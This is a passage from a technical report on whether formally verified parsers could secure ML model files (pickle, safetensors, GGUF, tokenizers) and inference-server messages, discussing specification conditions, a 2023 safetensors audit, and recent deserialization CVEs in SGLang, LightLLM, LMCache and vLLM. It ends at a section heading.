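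A pickle program can also save a value in a numbered store, called the memo, and reuse it. PyTorch needs this because two tensors can share the same raw data, and they must still share it after being saved and loaded. But a program can also use the memo to make a list that contains itself, or to build a pair that holds the same value twice, then a pair that holds that pair twice, and so on. After 30 rounds, a few hundred bytes describe a structure so large that code going through all of it would visit more than a billion items. A specification could prohibit loops and limit the total size, but PyTorch's current loader guarantees neither.

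Pickle offers several instructions for storing the number 5, so a parser that accepts them all cannot satisfy the byte round trip. It can still satisfy the value round trip, which is enough for a program that only needs the weights. The ZIP archive around the pickle program also needs a verified parser. ZIP files list the positions of their contents in a table, which is awkward to express with combinators. The archive needs no verified decompressor because torch.save does not compress it.

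With PyTorch's default table, such a parser would reject every checkpoint that weights_only rejects. In the PickleBall test, weights_only rejected 95 of 252 models, including all those from flair, YOLO and the audio library PyAnnote. The rejected files include some that contain whole model objects, arrays from the numerical library NumPy, or special types of tensor.

Some of these rejected files could be recovered. The 219 repositories containing them used only 36 different forbidden names, and a few popular libraries accounted for most uses. A specification could describe the most common names as data too. If a file contains a whole model object, a parser could treat unknown classes as inert records, similar to the stand-ins that PickleBall inserts, and extract the tensors inside them. The user would get the weights but would need to get the model's code from somewhere else.

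A verified pickle parser is feasible but hard to justify as a permanent loader, because a checkpoint that contains only weights can move to a simpler format. The parser would probably be most useful in a converter that reads old pickle files without calling anything they name and saves the weights as safetensors.

### The move to safetensors

Hugging Face released the data-only safetensors format in September 2022. It also runs a service that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors and proposes the converted file to the repository's owner. The original version of the service had to load the pickle file first. Casey and colleagues mention that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed in February 2024 how an attacker could use this step to hijack the service. A converter that never calls functions from the file would remove this risk.

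Casey and colleagues studied how existing projects adopted safetensors. They selected 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format and were still receiving updates in 2024. Of 4,889 changes to model files, 418 added safetensors files, and 95.7% of those came from the conversion service, so few owners converted a model themselves.

Most owners also ignored the service's proposals. Across some 35,000 repositories, 83.5% of the proposals were still open and owners had accepted only 13.9%, though the share accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Some developers reported that converted files failed to load or that models performed worse after conversion. Others valued safetensors files more for their faster loading than for their safety.

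Among the repositories that adopted safetensors, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch pickle files. A program that prefers safetensors will ignore these files, but an older program may still load them. An attacker who gains access to the repository can change a pickle file without changing the safetensors version.

On 8 April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced that safetensors had joined PyTorch and vLLM as one of its hosted projects. The Linux Foundation, which the PyTorch Foundation is part of, now holds the safetensors trademark and repository. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's site, used by tens of thousands of models. The safetensors developers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch can save models in this format. This could matter more than the change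 of ownership, because torch.save still writes pickle by default and was the most common way of saving models in every year that Casey and colleagues studied, up to 2024.

The two most recent counts of pickle files look very different. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Together, all repositories containing pickle, including those that also offered a safer format, had 2.1 billion downloads a month. Qin and colleagues looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%.

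The difference does not show that use fell by four fifths in a year, because the earlier count covers popular repositories of any age and the later one only new ones. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle files by their extensions, while Qin and colleagues excluded 580 files whose extensions suggested pickle but which did not need it. The most plausible reading is that most new popular models avoid pickle, while older ones still get many downloads. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published new pickle files that Qin and colleagues counted.

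### Other formats that carry code

Pickle is the most flexible of the model formats that can run code, and almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use it. Kellas and colleagues also count TorchScript and HDF5 among these formats. HDF5 is a general format for scientific data that older versions of the Keras library use for models. They say that ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, and TensorFlow's SavedModel permit operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, though they know of no real attacks.

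Keras model files mostly hold data, but they can also contain code. Most layers in a Keras model are standard types, so the file needs to store only their names, settings and weights. But a Lambda layer wraps any Python function the model's author chooses, and Keras can save that function's compiled code in the file. A program that loads the file and runs the model also runs that function. Keras's newer file format has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks such code from loading, but users can turn it off.

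A verified parser for the Keras format could check that the file is well formed and that the Lambda layer's code has the declared length, but it would still return the code intact. The specification would have to exclude Lambda layers to make files safe to load, and models that depend on them would stop working until somebody replaced those layers with standard ones.

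## Could verified parsers read safetensors, GGUF and tokenizer files?

A safetensors file contains no function calls, so its value depends only on its bytes, and a specification can define exactly which files are valid. The same is true of GGUF, the binary model format of llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that runs language models. Verified parsers could read both formats, but today's tools handle the JSON header in safetensors badly. They also handle GGUF's lists badly, because GGUF gives the number of items where 3D expects a size in bytes. Tokenizer files are harder because they can contain regular expressions and must agree with the checkpoint. There appears to be no published loader with a machine-checked proof for any of these formats, although a company could have a private one.

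### The layout of a safetensors file

A safetensors file has three parts, according to the library's documentation, docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes hold the header's size, N, with the least significant byte first. The next N bytes are the header, a JSON object that must begin with { and may end with spaces. The rest of the file is tensor data.

For each tensor, the header gives a name, an element type, a shape and two positions. The tensor starts at the first position and ends just before the second. Both positions are measured from the start of the data, not the start of the file. An optional entry called `__metadata__` holds pairs of strings.

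Suppose a file contains one tensor, w, with 2 rows and 3 columns of four-byte numbers. Its header could be:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

The header is 57 bytes long and the tensor takes up 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 bytes, so the whole file is 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes long.

A program can parse the header alone and load each tensor when it needs it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the format's most important features. The header of a file of several gigabytes takes up about one megabyte, according to the docs.rs documentation for *anamnesis*, an independent loader. A verified parser could therefore be several times slower than the existing one and still add almost nothing to the loading time.

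### When is a safetensors file valid?

Let S be the length of the file in bytes and D = S − 8 − N the length of its data. For each tensor, let B and E be the two positions, w the number of bits per element, and d₁ to dₖ the dimensions. A file is valid if it meets these conditions:

- S ≥ 8 and N ≤ S − 8.
- The header is JSON of the required form, and no object in it has the same key twice.
- For every tensor, B ≤ E and 8 × (E − B) = w × d₁ × … × dₖ.
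- In order of position, the first tensor starts at 0, each later one starts where the previous one ends, and the last one ends at D. If there are no tensors, D is 0.

The condition on N uses subtraction, like the length check in the first section, because 8 + N can wrap around to a small number. The condition on tensor length is in bits because safetensors now has a four-bit type, F4, which appears in onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io*. A tensor of three F4 elements takes up 12 bits, which is not a whole number of bytes, so no values of B and E make it valid.

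The condition on order rules out gaps and overlaps. It also keeps every tensor inside the data, since the end positions never decrease and the last one is D. The tensor lengths therefore add up to exactly D, and a program that adds them up to reserve memory can't get a total larger than the file.

The multiplication can overflow. A tensor of shape [2⁶², 4] has 2⁶⁴ elements, but a 64-bit calculation wraps around to zero. If an attacker also sets both positions to 0, the actual and expected lengths are both zero, and a loader that doesn't check for overflow accepts a tensor with an enormous shape and no data. When the program later accesses the first row, it tries to read four numbers from an empty buffer. The condition above uses the exact product, so the file is invalid.

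Even a loader that stops on overflow can reject a file that this specification allows. The shape [2⁶², 4, 0] describes an empty tensor, because one dimension is zero. A program that multiplies from left to right overflows before it reaches the zero and rejects the file, but it accepts [0, 2⁶², 4], which is also empty. Nobody could prove this program correct against the specification. The developer could check for a zero before multiplying, or change the specification to exclude such shapes. Either choice is safe, but if developers choose differently, some loaders will accept the file and others will reject it.

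### What the 2023 review found

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library in March 2023. Two consultants spent a week on the review. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, none of high severity. Nine concerned data validation.

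The library checked that each tensor started where the previous one ended, but not that the last one ended where the file did. If a file had too little data, the library loaded it and then panicked when a program tried to read the missing tensor. The library ignored any extra data, so an attacker could append a Keras model and make two programs load different models from the same file. The reviewers made their report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive, which contains four more files that are each valid in two formats.

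The library also multiplied dimensions without checking for overflow, as in the example with 2⁶². Rust does not check for overflow in release builds, the optimised versions that users run.

The JSON finding concerns how other parsers handle duplicate keys. If a header defines w twice, with different positions, the library's JSON parser correctly rejects it, but Python's built-in parser keeps the second definition and a popular Go parser uses the first. Loaders built on those two parsers would read different weights from the same file. An independent Python loader already accepted duplicate keys without a warning.

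Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. The table lists those that concern the format or the use of parsed tensors.

| Finding | Related condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positions not compared with the size of the data | last tensor ends at D | library rejects extra data |
| Size calculation can wrap around | length matches the true product | library checks for overflow |
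| Duplicate JSON keys handled differently | no key appears twice | better documentation |
| Tensors with no elements accepted | none, unless the format prohibits them | still accepted |
| Requests for part of a tensor not compared with its shape | none, since this happens after parsing | library checks the shape |
| Infinite and "not a number" values accepted | none, since any bits are valid data | better documentation |

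Hugging Face prohibited empty tensors at first but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries write them. A specification based only on the reviewers' recommendations would have rejected real models.

The format now prohibits duplicate keys, but documenting the rule is a weak fix for the JSON problem because the developers of each loader still have to enforce it. Small differences between loaders are easy to find. For example, OCaml's *nx* package includes a separate safetensors loader that defines errors for oversized headers, invalid positions, overflow and incomplete data. It also defines an error for a header that starts with the wrong character, but a comment marks that error as "reserved for future parity", which suggests that the loader did not yet enforce the rule when its developers wrote the comment.

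### What would proofs add to Rust?

Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library "strong" on memory safety and "weak" on arithmetic. The core library contained no unsafe code, which is code whose memory safety Rust's compiler cannot guarantee. When a bad position led outside the data, Rust's bounds check stopped the program. But Rust's memory-safety checks did not catch the appended files or the duplicate keys, because neither causes an invalid memory access.

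Testing had not caught these problems either, although the library had fuzzers for deserialization and tests that ran more than 87% of its lines. Few tests used malformed files, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss cases where a loader accepts a file it should reject.

The reviewers wrote another test that generated 100 random sets of tensors, serialized each one and read it back. According to a comment in its code, the generated tensors are too small for their sizes to overflow, so the test could never have found the overflow described in the same report. It also checks only the round trip from values to bytes and back, so every file it reads comes from the library's own serializer and none is malformed.

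A verification tool would have rejected the original multiplication without needing a failing example, just as EverParse rejects a subtraction that might go below zero. Verus, the tool behind Vest, applies the same kind of check to Rust code.

Appended data is a less clear case. A verified parser is guaranteed to reject it only if the specification forbids it, and in early 2023 the format's documentation did not settle whether extra bytes were allowed. Someone could have written a specification that allowed them and proved the old behaviour correct. But anyone writing a formal specification has to decide how to treat every byte, so the question would probably have come up before the format spread.

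A proof about the parser would also not have ruled out the error found in selecting parts of tensors. If a program requested rows 5 to 9 of a tensor with two rows, the library would panic or return the wrong data, even though the file was valid and the parser had read it correctly. To rule out this error, a developer has to write a specification for the function that selects rows and prove that the function meets it.

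### Dealing with the JSON header

The tools in the fourth section that produce fast code cannot describe JSON of unlimited depth, but a safetensors header is only three levels deep. The outer object contains one object per tensor, and each of those contains lists of numbers. A specification that prohibits extra fields therefore needs no recursion.

JSON is the harder part because it is text. A parser has to skip optional spaces, convert decimal digits to numbers and decode escapes. For example, "\u0077" is another way to write "w", so a check for duplicate keys has to decode the keys before comparing them.

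Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that the next version of the format have a binary header, a version number and a fixed signature at the start of the file. They suggested describing the header in Kaitai Struct, a language whose parser generator is unverified. A binary header would also suit 3D or Vest. But the documentation on docs.rs still specifies JSON, and a new version would not remove the need to read existing files.

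Verifying only the arithmetic would take less work. An ordinary JSON parser would turn the header into a table of names, types, shapes and positions, and a short verified function would check the table against the file's size. A bug in the JSON parser could still attach the wrong name to a tensor or overlook a duplicate, but the verified check would keep any tensor that extends past the end of the file from reaching the rest of the program.

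A stronger approach would use a verified serializer to check an unverified parser. Let s be a serializer that writes headers in one fixed style, with a proof that two different tables never produce the same bytes. The parser proposes a table v, and the program compares s(v) with the header in the file. If they match, v is the only table those bytes can represent, so it doesn't matter how the parser found it. The extra work is small because the header is small. However, the program would reject a header with even one unexpected space, so files from other writers would have to be converted first.

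Neither approach covers formats stored inside the header's strings. Zhu and colleagues extend safetensors to hold encrypted weights, storing keys, access policies and a digital signature in `__metadata__`. An ordinary safetensors loader accepts such a file and returns the encrypted bytes as if they were weights. A program that uses the keys and policies needs a separate parser for each.

### How GGUF differs

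GGUF packs everything needed to run a model into one file, including the tokenizer. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, also stores its models in this format. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification from the library beneath llama.cpp, gives this layout:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | the letters GGUF, the version (3), the number of tensors, the number of metadata entries |
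| Metadata | for each entry, a key, a type and a value |
| Tensor table | for each tensor, a name, its dimensions, an element type and a position |
| Padding | zero bytes up to the next multiple of the alignment |
| Tensor data | the weights, with padding between tensors |

Each string starts with its length as an eight-byte number. A metadata value has one of 13 types, and an array stores the type and number of its elements before the elements. Tensors are aligned to 32 bytes unless a metadata entry called general.alignment changes this. With the default, the 24-byte tensor from the earlier example needs 8 bytes of padding before the next tensor. A GGUF specification therefore has to allow gaps, which safetensors prohibits, and should require them to contain only zeros.

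The length of a tensor is also harder to calculate because GGUF files often store compressed weights in blocks. One type, MXFP4, packs 32 weights into 17 bytes, so a row of 4,096 weights has 128 blocks and takes up 2,176 bytes. A row of 4,100 weights is invalid because it would not fill a whole number of blocks. The specification lists 32 element types in current use, and a verified parser would need the correct block size for each.

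The rules for GGUF's file structure do not require metadata keys to be unique, and they do not state whether two tensors may share the same data. According to the specification, there is also no way to tell whether a file is big-endian (most significant byte first). In practice, a parser could use the version field, since the number 3 is stored as 03 00 00 00 in little-endian order and 00 00 00 03 in big-endian order. A strict parser could require the little-endian form and reject every big-endian file.

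### The overflow in llama.cpp

On 10 July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded an integer overflow in the llama.cpp function that reads GGUF files. A malicious file could make the program read and write outside the memory it had reserved. The flaw has a severity score of 8.9 out of 10, and the entry lists all versions before the fix as affected.

OSV does not specify which calculation overflowed, but an invented example shows how such an error can happen. Suppose a loader adds up the sizes of all the tensors, reserves that much memory and then copies the tensors into it. An attacker declares two tensors of 2⁶³ bytes each and one of 64 bytes. Each size fits in 64 bits, so a check on individual tensors passes. The total is 2⁶⁴ + 64, which wraps around to 64. The loader reserves 64 bytes and writes past the end of them while copying the first tensor.

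A specification could require every tensor to lie within the file. This would rule out the example, since no real file has 2⁶³ bytes, but the total could still overflow if tensors may overlap. A table entry for a tensor with one dimension and an empty name takes 32 bytes, so a file of about 64 gigabytes could hold 2³⁵ bytes of data and 2³⁰ entries, each describing a tensor that covers all the data. The sizes would add up to 2⁶⁵ and wrap around to zero, even though every tensor is inside the file.

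The specification should therefore prohibit overlaps, or the proof should also cover the calculation of the total, even if that happens after parsing.

### A GGUF specification in 3D

The 3D manual includes a specification for ELF, a format for compiled programs, whose header also points to tables elsewhere in the file. The caller passes the file size to the validator, which checks each position against it.

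The same method works for an entry in GGUF's tensor table. This sketch handles only tensors with two dimensions and four-byte floating-point elements, which GGUF calls type 0:

```
typedef struct _MATRIX(UINT64 DataSize) {
  UINT64 NameLength { NameLength <= 64 };
  UINT8  Name[:byte-size (UINT32) NameLength];
  UINT32 Dimensions { Dimensions == 2 };
  UINT64 Columns { 0 < Columns && Columns <= DataSize / 4 };
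  UINT64 Rows { Rows <= DataSize / 4 / Columns };
  UINT32 Type { Type == 0 };
  UINT64 Offset { Offset / 32 * 32 == Offset &&
                  Offset <= DataSize - 4 * Columns * Rows };
} MATRIX;
```

If there are 24 bytes of data and the tensor has 3 columns, the validator allows at most 24 / 4 / 3 = 2 rows. A tensor with 2 rows fills all the data, so Offset must be 0. The limits on Columns and Rows also ensure that 4 × Columns × Rows is never larger than DataSize, so neither the multiplication nor the subtraction can wrap around. F* would have to prove this using Z3, which is less reliable when a proof multiplies two unknown numbers, so an engineer might have to rearrange the condition or supply part of the proof.

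Extending the sketch to a whole file runs into several limits of 3D.

GGUF gives the number of metadata entries, tensors and array elements, but Project Everest states that array sizes in 3D are always in bytes. For an array of four-byte numbers, the size in bytes is the count multiplied by 4. The size of a list of 50,000 strings can't be calculated from the count, because the strings differ in length.

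An engineer could specify one entry in 3D and write a C loop that calls the validator on each entry. The loop would be short, but F* would not verify it, and a mistake in moving from one entry to the next would undermine the proofs about individual entries. Adding counted arrays to 3D would be better. This should be feasible, because PulseParse already handles them in CBOR, and the developers of 3D expect to add more kinds of variable-length array.

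An array in 3D can have at most 4,294,967,295 bytes, and by default the generated function also takes the length of its input as a 32-bit number. Many checkpoints are larger than that. The 3D specification for ELF treats the rest of the file as an array of bytes, so it rejects any file where that part exceeds the array limit.

A GGUF specification can avoid this by leaving out the weights, so that the validator reads only the header, the metadata and the tensor table. DataSize is a 64-bit parameter, and Project Everest also supports input streams with 64-bit lengths, for which the program supplies functions to read or skip bytes. The limit on the size of each array remains, but few strings or metadata arrays should come close to it.

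GGUF arrays can contain other arrays, nested to any depth, but 3D has no recursion. The counting method that PulseParse uses for CBOR would work here because every GGUF array starts with its element count. A simpler option is to allow one or two levels and reject anything deeper, after checking that real models do not need more.

**Entries in any order.** The alignment determines which positions are valid, but general.alignment can appear anywhere in the metadata or not at all. A condition in 3D can refer to earlier fields and to parameters, but the alignment is in whichever entry has that key. The engineer could use one specification for the metadata, with an action that saves the alignment, and pass the saved value to another specification for the tensor table, but F* would not prove that the action saved the right value. The specification should also prohibit duplicate keys, because if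 the metadata contains two alignments, one loader might use the first and another the last.

A verified GGUF parser is still possible despite these limits. Most of them come from 3D's notation, and an engineer could avoid those by writing the parser directly in F* or Verus, though this would require more proofs.

A 3D specification would be useful even before it replaced any code. Project Everest's tool can use Z3 to generate files that satisfy a specification and files that violate it, and llama.cpp's developers could run their existing loader on both. The tool can also compare two specifications and produce a file that only one of them accepts. If engineers described the behaviour of two loaders in 3D, this comparison would find disagreements like the one about duplicate keys.

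### Files that change while a program reads them

Safetensors and GGUF both let a program map a file into memory. The operating system makes the file's contents available at a range of addresses and reads them from disk as the program needs them. This avoids a separate copy of the weights, which could take up tens of gigabytes. But another program with permission to write to the file may be able to change it after the parser has checked it.

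EverParse protects against double fetches only until the validator finishes, and Project Everest leaves the program responsible for later reads. If an action saves a pointer to a tensor's name, the program will read the name again from the mapped file, where it may have changed. Rust doesn't protect against such changes either. In the 2023 review, the small amount of unsafe code in the safetensors library's Python interface was related to memory mapping.

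The best solution is probably to copy the header, the metadata and the tensor table into private memory and validate the copy. They are small, so this takes little time or memory. The weights can stay in the mapped file. If an attacker changes them during use, the model's output will change, but the sizes and positions the program relies on will stay the same.

Another program can also shorten a mapped file after the parser has checked it. On Linux, reading the missing part then usually crashes the process. A proof that the position was inside the file doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the file's length at the time of the check. The operator can prevent the crash by making model files read-only for every other program, or the loader can copy the weights too.

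### A hardened loader without proofs

Anamnesis, the independent loader mentioned above, has several safeguards but no formal verification. It is written in Rust and reads safetensors, GGUF and PyTorch files. A program that uses it can limit the size of a single memory allocation, the total memory, the number of items and the expansion ratio of compressed data, and the loader enforces these limits before it reserves memory. Its developers test whether it panics by fuzzing it and giving it a set of hostile files. Some of its functions avoid memory mapping so that a shortened file cannot crash the program.

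Limits like these would also be useful in a verified loader, because a valid file can still be too large for the machine. They are optional in anamnesis, and a program that doesn't set them gets only the built-in limits for each format.

The loader also had an error that neither Rust nor the loader's own tests caught. Some compressed formats store two four-bit weights in each byte, and anamnesis read the two halves in the wrong order. The tests passed because their expected results came from the developers' own version of the same formula. The developers found the mistake when they used the loader in another project, and they now compare its output with that of the original libraries. A proof would also have missed the error if its specification had contained the wrong order.

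### Tokenizer files

Tokenizers are stored in several formats. Many models have a JSON file, tokenizer.json. Models that use SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google, have a Protocol Buffers file, and GGUF files store the tokenizer in their metadata. The contents are similar across formats, with a numbered list of tokens, called the vocabulary, and often an ordered list of merge rules, which join short tokens into longer ones. For example, one rule might join "l" and "o" into "lo", and a later rule might join "lo" and "w" into "low".

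Much of this fits a specification well. Every token needs its own number, and both parts of each merge rule and their result must be in the vocabulary. If "low" is missing, a tokenizer that applies the second rule has no number to return. Checking these conditions requires looking up tokens in a table, which 3D cannot express, but a programmer could state and prove them in F* or Verus.

Some conditions involve more than one part of a file. GGUF stores tokens in one metadata array and their scores, which the tokenizer uses to choose between possible splits, in another. If a file has 32,000 tokens and 10 scores, a loader that doesn't check the lengths will read past the end of the scores. The two arrays can come in either order, so they raise the same problem as the alignment.

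Scores should also be finite numbers. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with the floating-point value "not a number" are always false, so a tokenizer that searches for the highest score may pick the wrong one or find none. F* lacks support for floating-point numbers, but a parser can exclude this value without arithmetic. The eight exponent bits of a four-byte floating-point number are all 1 only if the value is infinite or not a number. A 3D specification could describe the score as a group of bit fields and require the exponent to differ from 255.

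Other conditions involve the checkpoint. Every token number selects a row in the embedding table, which is one of the model's tensors. If the tokenizer produces the number 50,000 and the table has 32,000 rows, the program will look for a row that does not exist. A parser that reads only the tokenizer file cannot detect this. It could take the number of rows as a parameter, as the TCP validator takes the length of the segment, but the program would have to read the checkpoint's header first.

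A JSON tokenizer file has the same problems as the safetensors header, but worse. If "cat" appears in the vocabulary twice, with IDs 5 and 9, two parsers may turn the same sentence into different token IDs. The file's steps for cleaning up and splitting text can be grouped into sequences nested inside other sequences. Because the format is recursive, a specification would need to set a maximum depth.

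For SentencePiece files, the verified compiler for Protocol Buffers by Ye and Delaware is a possible starting point, but it would fully cover only the outer message. A SentencePiece model can include a compiled table for replacing characters, stored as a block of bytes. The table is a search tree laid out as an array, in which entries determine the positions of other entries. The outer parser would treat the table as a string of bytes and check only its length. Someone would have to specify separately that no search can leave the array, and either check this when the file loads or prove that the search code checks every step.

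Regular expressions are the hardest part. Many tokenizers use one to split text into words before applying the merge rules, and the file's author chooses it. A parser can check that the expression is well formed, but it can't easily predict how long matching will take. Some matching programs try one possibility at a time and go back when it fails. Given the expression (a+)+$ and 30 letters "a" followed by a "b", such a program may try 2²⁹ ways to divide up the letters, more than 500 million, before reporting no match.

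A loader could use a matching program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, but these programs do not support every feature that existing regular expressions use. Alternatively, it could accept only expressions from a fixed list. This would be easy to specify and verify because the parser would only have to compare strings, but somebody would have to extend the list whenever a new model used an expression that wasn't on it.

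## Could verified parsers protect inference servers?

Verified parsers could protect the inference server code that reads tensors and small structured messages. They alone would not have prevented the most serious recent flaws, because several servers passed network messages straight to pickle, which runs the sender's code even when its loader is correct. Those servers first need a message format that holds only data. Images, audio and video are the hardest inputs to verify.

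### Public requests and internal messages

Most clients send requests as JSON over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Some servers also accept gRPC, a system for calling functions on another machine. gRPC encodes messages in Protocol Buffers and sends them over HTTP/2. SGLang, a widely used open-source inference server, accepts both JSON over HTTP and gRPC. According to SGLang's *Environment Variables*, its native gRPC interface requires the project's Rust server.

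Verified tools come closer to handling gRPC requests than JSON requests, because Ye and Delaware's compiler covers Protocol Buffers, though not the HTTP/2 layer underneath. JSON requests present all the difficulties of a safetensors header, and their structure is less predictable. For example, a client that lets the model call outside tools describes each tool's inputs in a JSON object that can be deeply nested.

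A request can also be valid JSON and still break the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a llama.cpp setting for how many tokens to discard once the model's context is full. The server read this number from the request without checking whether it was negative, and a negative number could make the server write outside its memory. A parser verified only for JSON would accept the request, so the specification has to describe the request itself, including the range of each number. In CDDL, declaring the number as `uint` instead of `int` excludes negative values.

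Verified parsers could also control who reaches which address on a server. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* describes a gate that reduces each HTTP request to a 75-byte block containing the sender's role, the method, a number for the address and up to eight rules. A 3D validator accepts the block only if a rule matches, and unused rules match nothing. The role comes from the login session, so an attacker cannot claim a higher one in a header. Such a gate might help protect the addresses that vLLM's guide lists as unprotected. It matches only exact addresses, without wildcards, and does not examine the JSON body, so a permitted client could still send a malformed tensor.

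A large model may run on several groups of machines, with one processing prompts, another generating answers, and a third turning images into numbers for the model. These machines exchange requests, settings and tensors, often through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Pickle, Python's built-in serializer, is tempting for these messages because developers don't have to design a format.

### Pickle on open sockets

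In March 2026 CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published two in SGLang. CVE-2026-3059 was in the module that generates images and video, and CVE-2026-3060 in the system that spreads image encoding over several machines. Both components passed any data that arrived on a ZeroMQ socket to pickle without checking who had sent it. Antiproof, whose researchers found the first flaw independently, reports that the image and video module's socket listened on every network interface, regardless of the address the operator had chosen.

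Antiproof also found CVE-2026-7301, the same mistake on another socket in that module. This socket listened on the address the operator chose, but every serving example in SGLang's installation guide used the setting that exposes it. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another vulnerability, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup system for models whose parts run on different machines.

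Other projects made the same mistake. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes a flaw in LightLLM, another inference server, which unpickled messages sent to the addresses where worker machines register. LightLLM refused to start if the operator tried to restrict it to local connections. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records another critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM from September.

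A flaw in LMCache, which stores intermediate results for servers such as vLLM, shows why the order of checks matters. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the program unpickled part of a message while still reading its arguments, before it checked the message's type. This is the shotgun parser that Bratus and colleagues warned about. LMCache accepts only local connections by default in the affected mode, but the project's example cluster configuration made it listen on every network interface.

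In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers and reached other systems from there, according to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including some in the company's confidential mode.

### Filters, signatures or a new format

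In March 2026, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026) proposed fixing this kind of flaw in SGLang by replacing pickle with a filtered version that permits only certain imports. The filter added a negligible 0.3 to 0.5 microseconds per message. But a reviewer objected that attackers could still get around it and that extending its lists would become "a game of cat and mouse". Pickle scanners have the same weakness.

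The developers then considered two alternatives. One was MessagePack, a binary format for JSON-like data. It cannot call functions, but it has no type for PyTorch tensors, so someone would have to define how to encode them. The other was HMAC, an authentication method in which the sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and discards the message if the codes differ. The reviewer pointed out that NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM creates such a key when the server starts and shares it with the participating machines.

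HMAC would have stopped an outsider from exploiting the flaws in these internal channels if the receiver checked each message's authentication code before unpickling it. Adding HMAC requires less rewriting than adopting a new format. However, an attacker who takes over one machine gets the key and can sign malicious pickles for all the others. A data-only format also protects the machines from one another, which matters in an attack like the one on NEAR AI, where the attacker entered through a single server. The two measures work well together because HMAC blocks false but correctly formatted messages from outsiders, which a data-only format would accept.

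A verified parser becomes useful once the format holds only data. Even then, a hand-written MessagePack parser in C could misread a length. CBOR, which serves much the same purpose as MessagePack, already has a verified parser.

Another reviewer thought the flaws were less severe than their scores suggested, because inference servers usually run inside guarded private networks. The danger does depend on exposure, but the SGLang guide and the LMCache example both showed users how to open the vulnerable sockets, so operators who followed the documentation may have had less protection than the reviewer assumed.

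It is hard to tell which SGLang flaws the project has fixed. CERT/CC names version 0.5.10 as the fix for both March flaws. One of the changes it cites originally covered both, but zwang86 removed those parts before the merge and kept only a fix for a script that replays saved requests, so any fix for the network flaws must have come from another change. In July, CERT/CC reported that the developers had begun moving to MessagePack, that pickle was still the default for internal messages, and that CVE-2026-14890 had no patch. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14890* lists versions up to 0.5.14 as affected, and Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* mentions a patch that CERT/CC has not confirmed. SGLang's current settings let image encoders communicate only over HTTP or gRPC, which suggests that the ZeroMQ channel behind CVE-2026-3060 has been removed.

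OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists only LMCache versions before 0.5.6 as affected, so 0.5.6 presumably contains a fix. In February, CVE Reports listed no fixed version of LightLLM.

### Code inside a public request

CVE-2026-7304 involved a public request rather than an internal message. SGLang can let a client supply a function that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens. Antiproof found that the server loaded this function with dill, an extension of pickle that can also store functions. The client sent the dill data as hexadecimal digits inside a JSON text, which was itself inside a field of the JSON request. A verified JSON parser would have passed those digits on unchanged, so it would not have prevented the vulnerability.

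The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommended it for serving two popular models. Authentication would help only if the operator trusted every client to run code on the server. A safer design would have the operator install a few functions in advance. Each request would name one and give its parameters, and a parser could check both against a specification. Clients could no longer send their own functions. Antiproof knew of no official patch as of 15 May 2026.

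The same researchers found that SGLang used the file name supplied by the client to choose where to save an uploaded image (CVE-2026-7302), so a name containing "../" could place the file outside the upload directory. A specification could prohibit slashes in file names, but the server doesn't need the client's file name and could generate its own.

### Tensors that contradict themselves

Authentication and a data-only format would not have prevented CVE-2025-62164 in vLLM. The server let clients send prompt embeddings, the arrays of numbers that a model normally computes from a prompt's text. It loaded them with PyTorch's weights_only option on, so the problem was in the data rather than in a function call.

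A client could send vLLM an embedding as a sparse tensor, which stores only the non-zero values, their positions and the overall shape. If the shape is [4] but a value's position is 9, a program converting the tensor to an ordinary one reserves space for four elements and writes the value outside that space. According to OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE*, PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking sparse tensors for such contradictions by default. vLLM checked the elements' type but not their positions, so a client could corrupt the server's memory. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

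A verified parser would fit this case well. If a sparse tensor has dimensions d₁ to dₖ and one of its values has the position (i₁, …, iₖ), the specification needs this condition:

0 ≤ iⱼ < dⱼ, for every j from 1 to k

It also needs as many positions as values and a limit on the size of the full tensor. The simplest remedy is to accept only dense tensors, for instance in a safetensors file. Most values in a prompt embedding are nonzero, so a sparse format saves little space.

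### The llama.cpp RPC server

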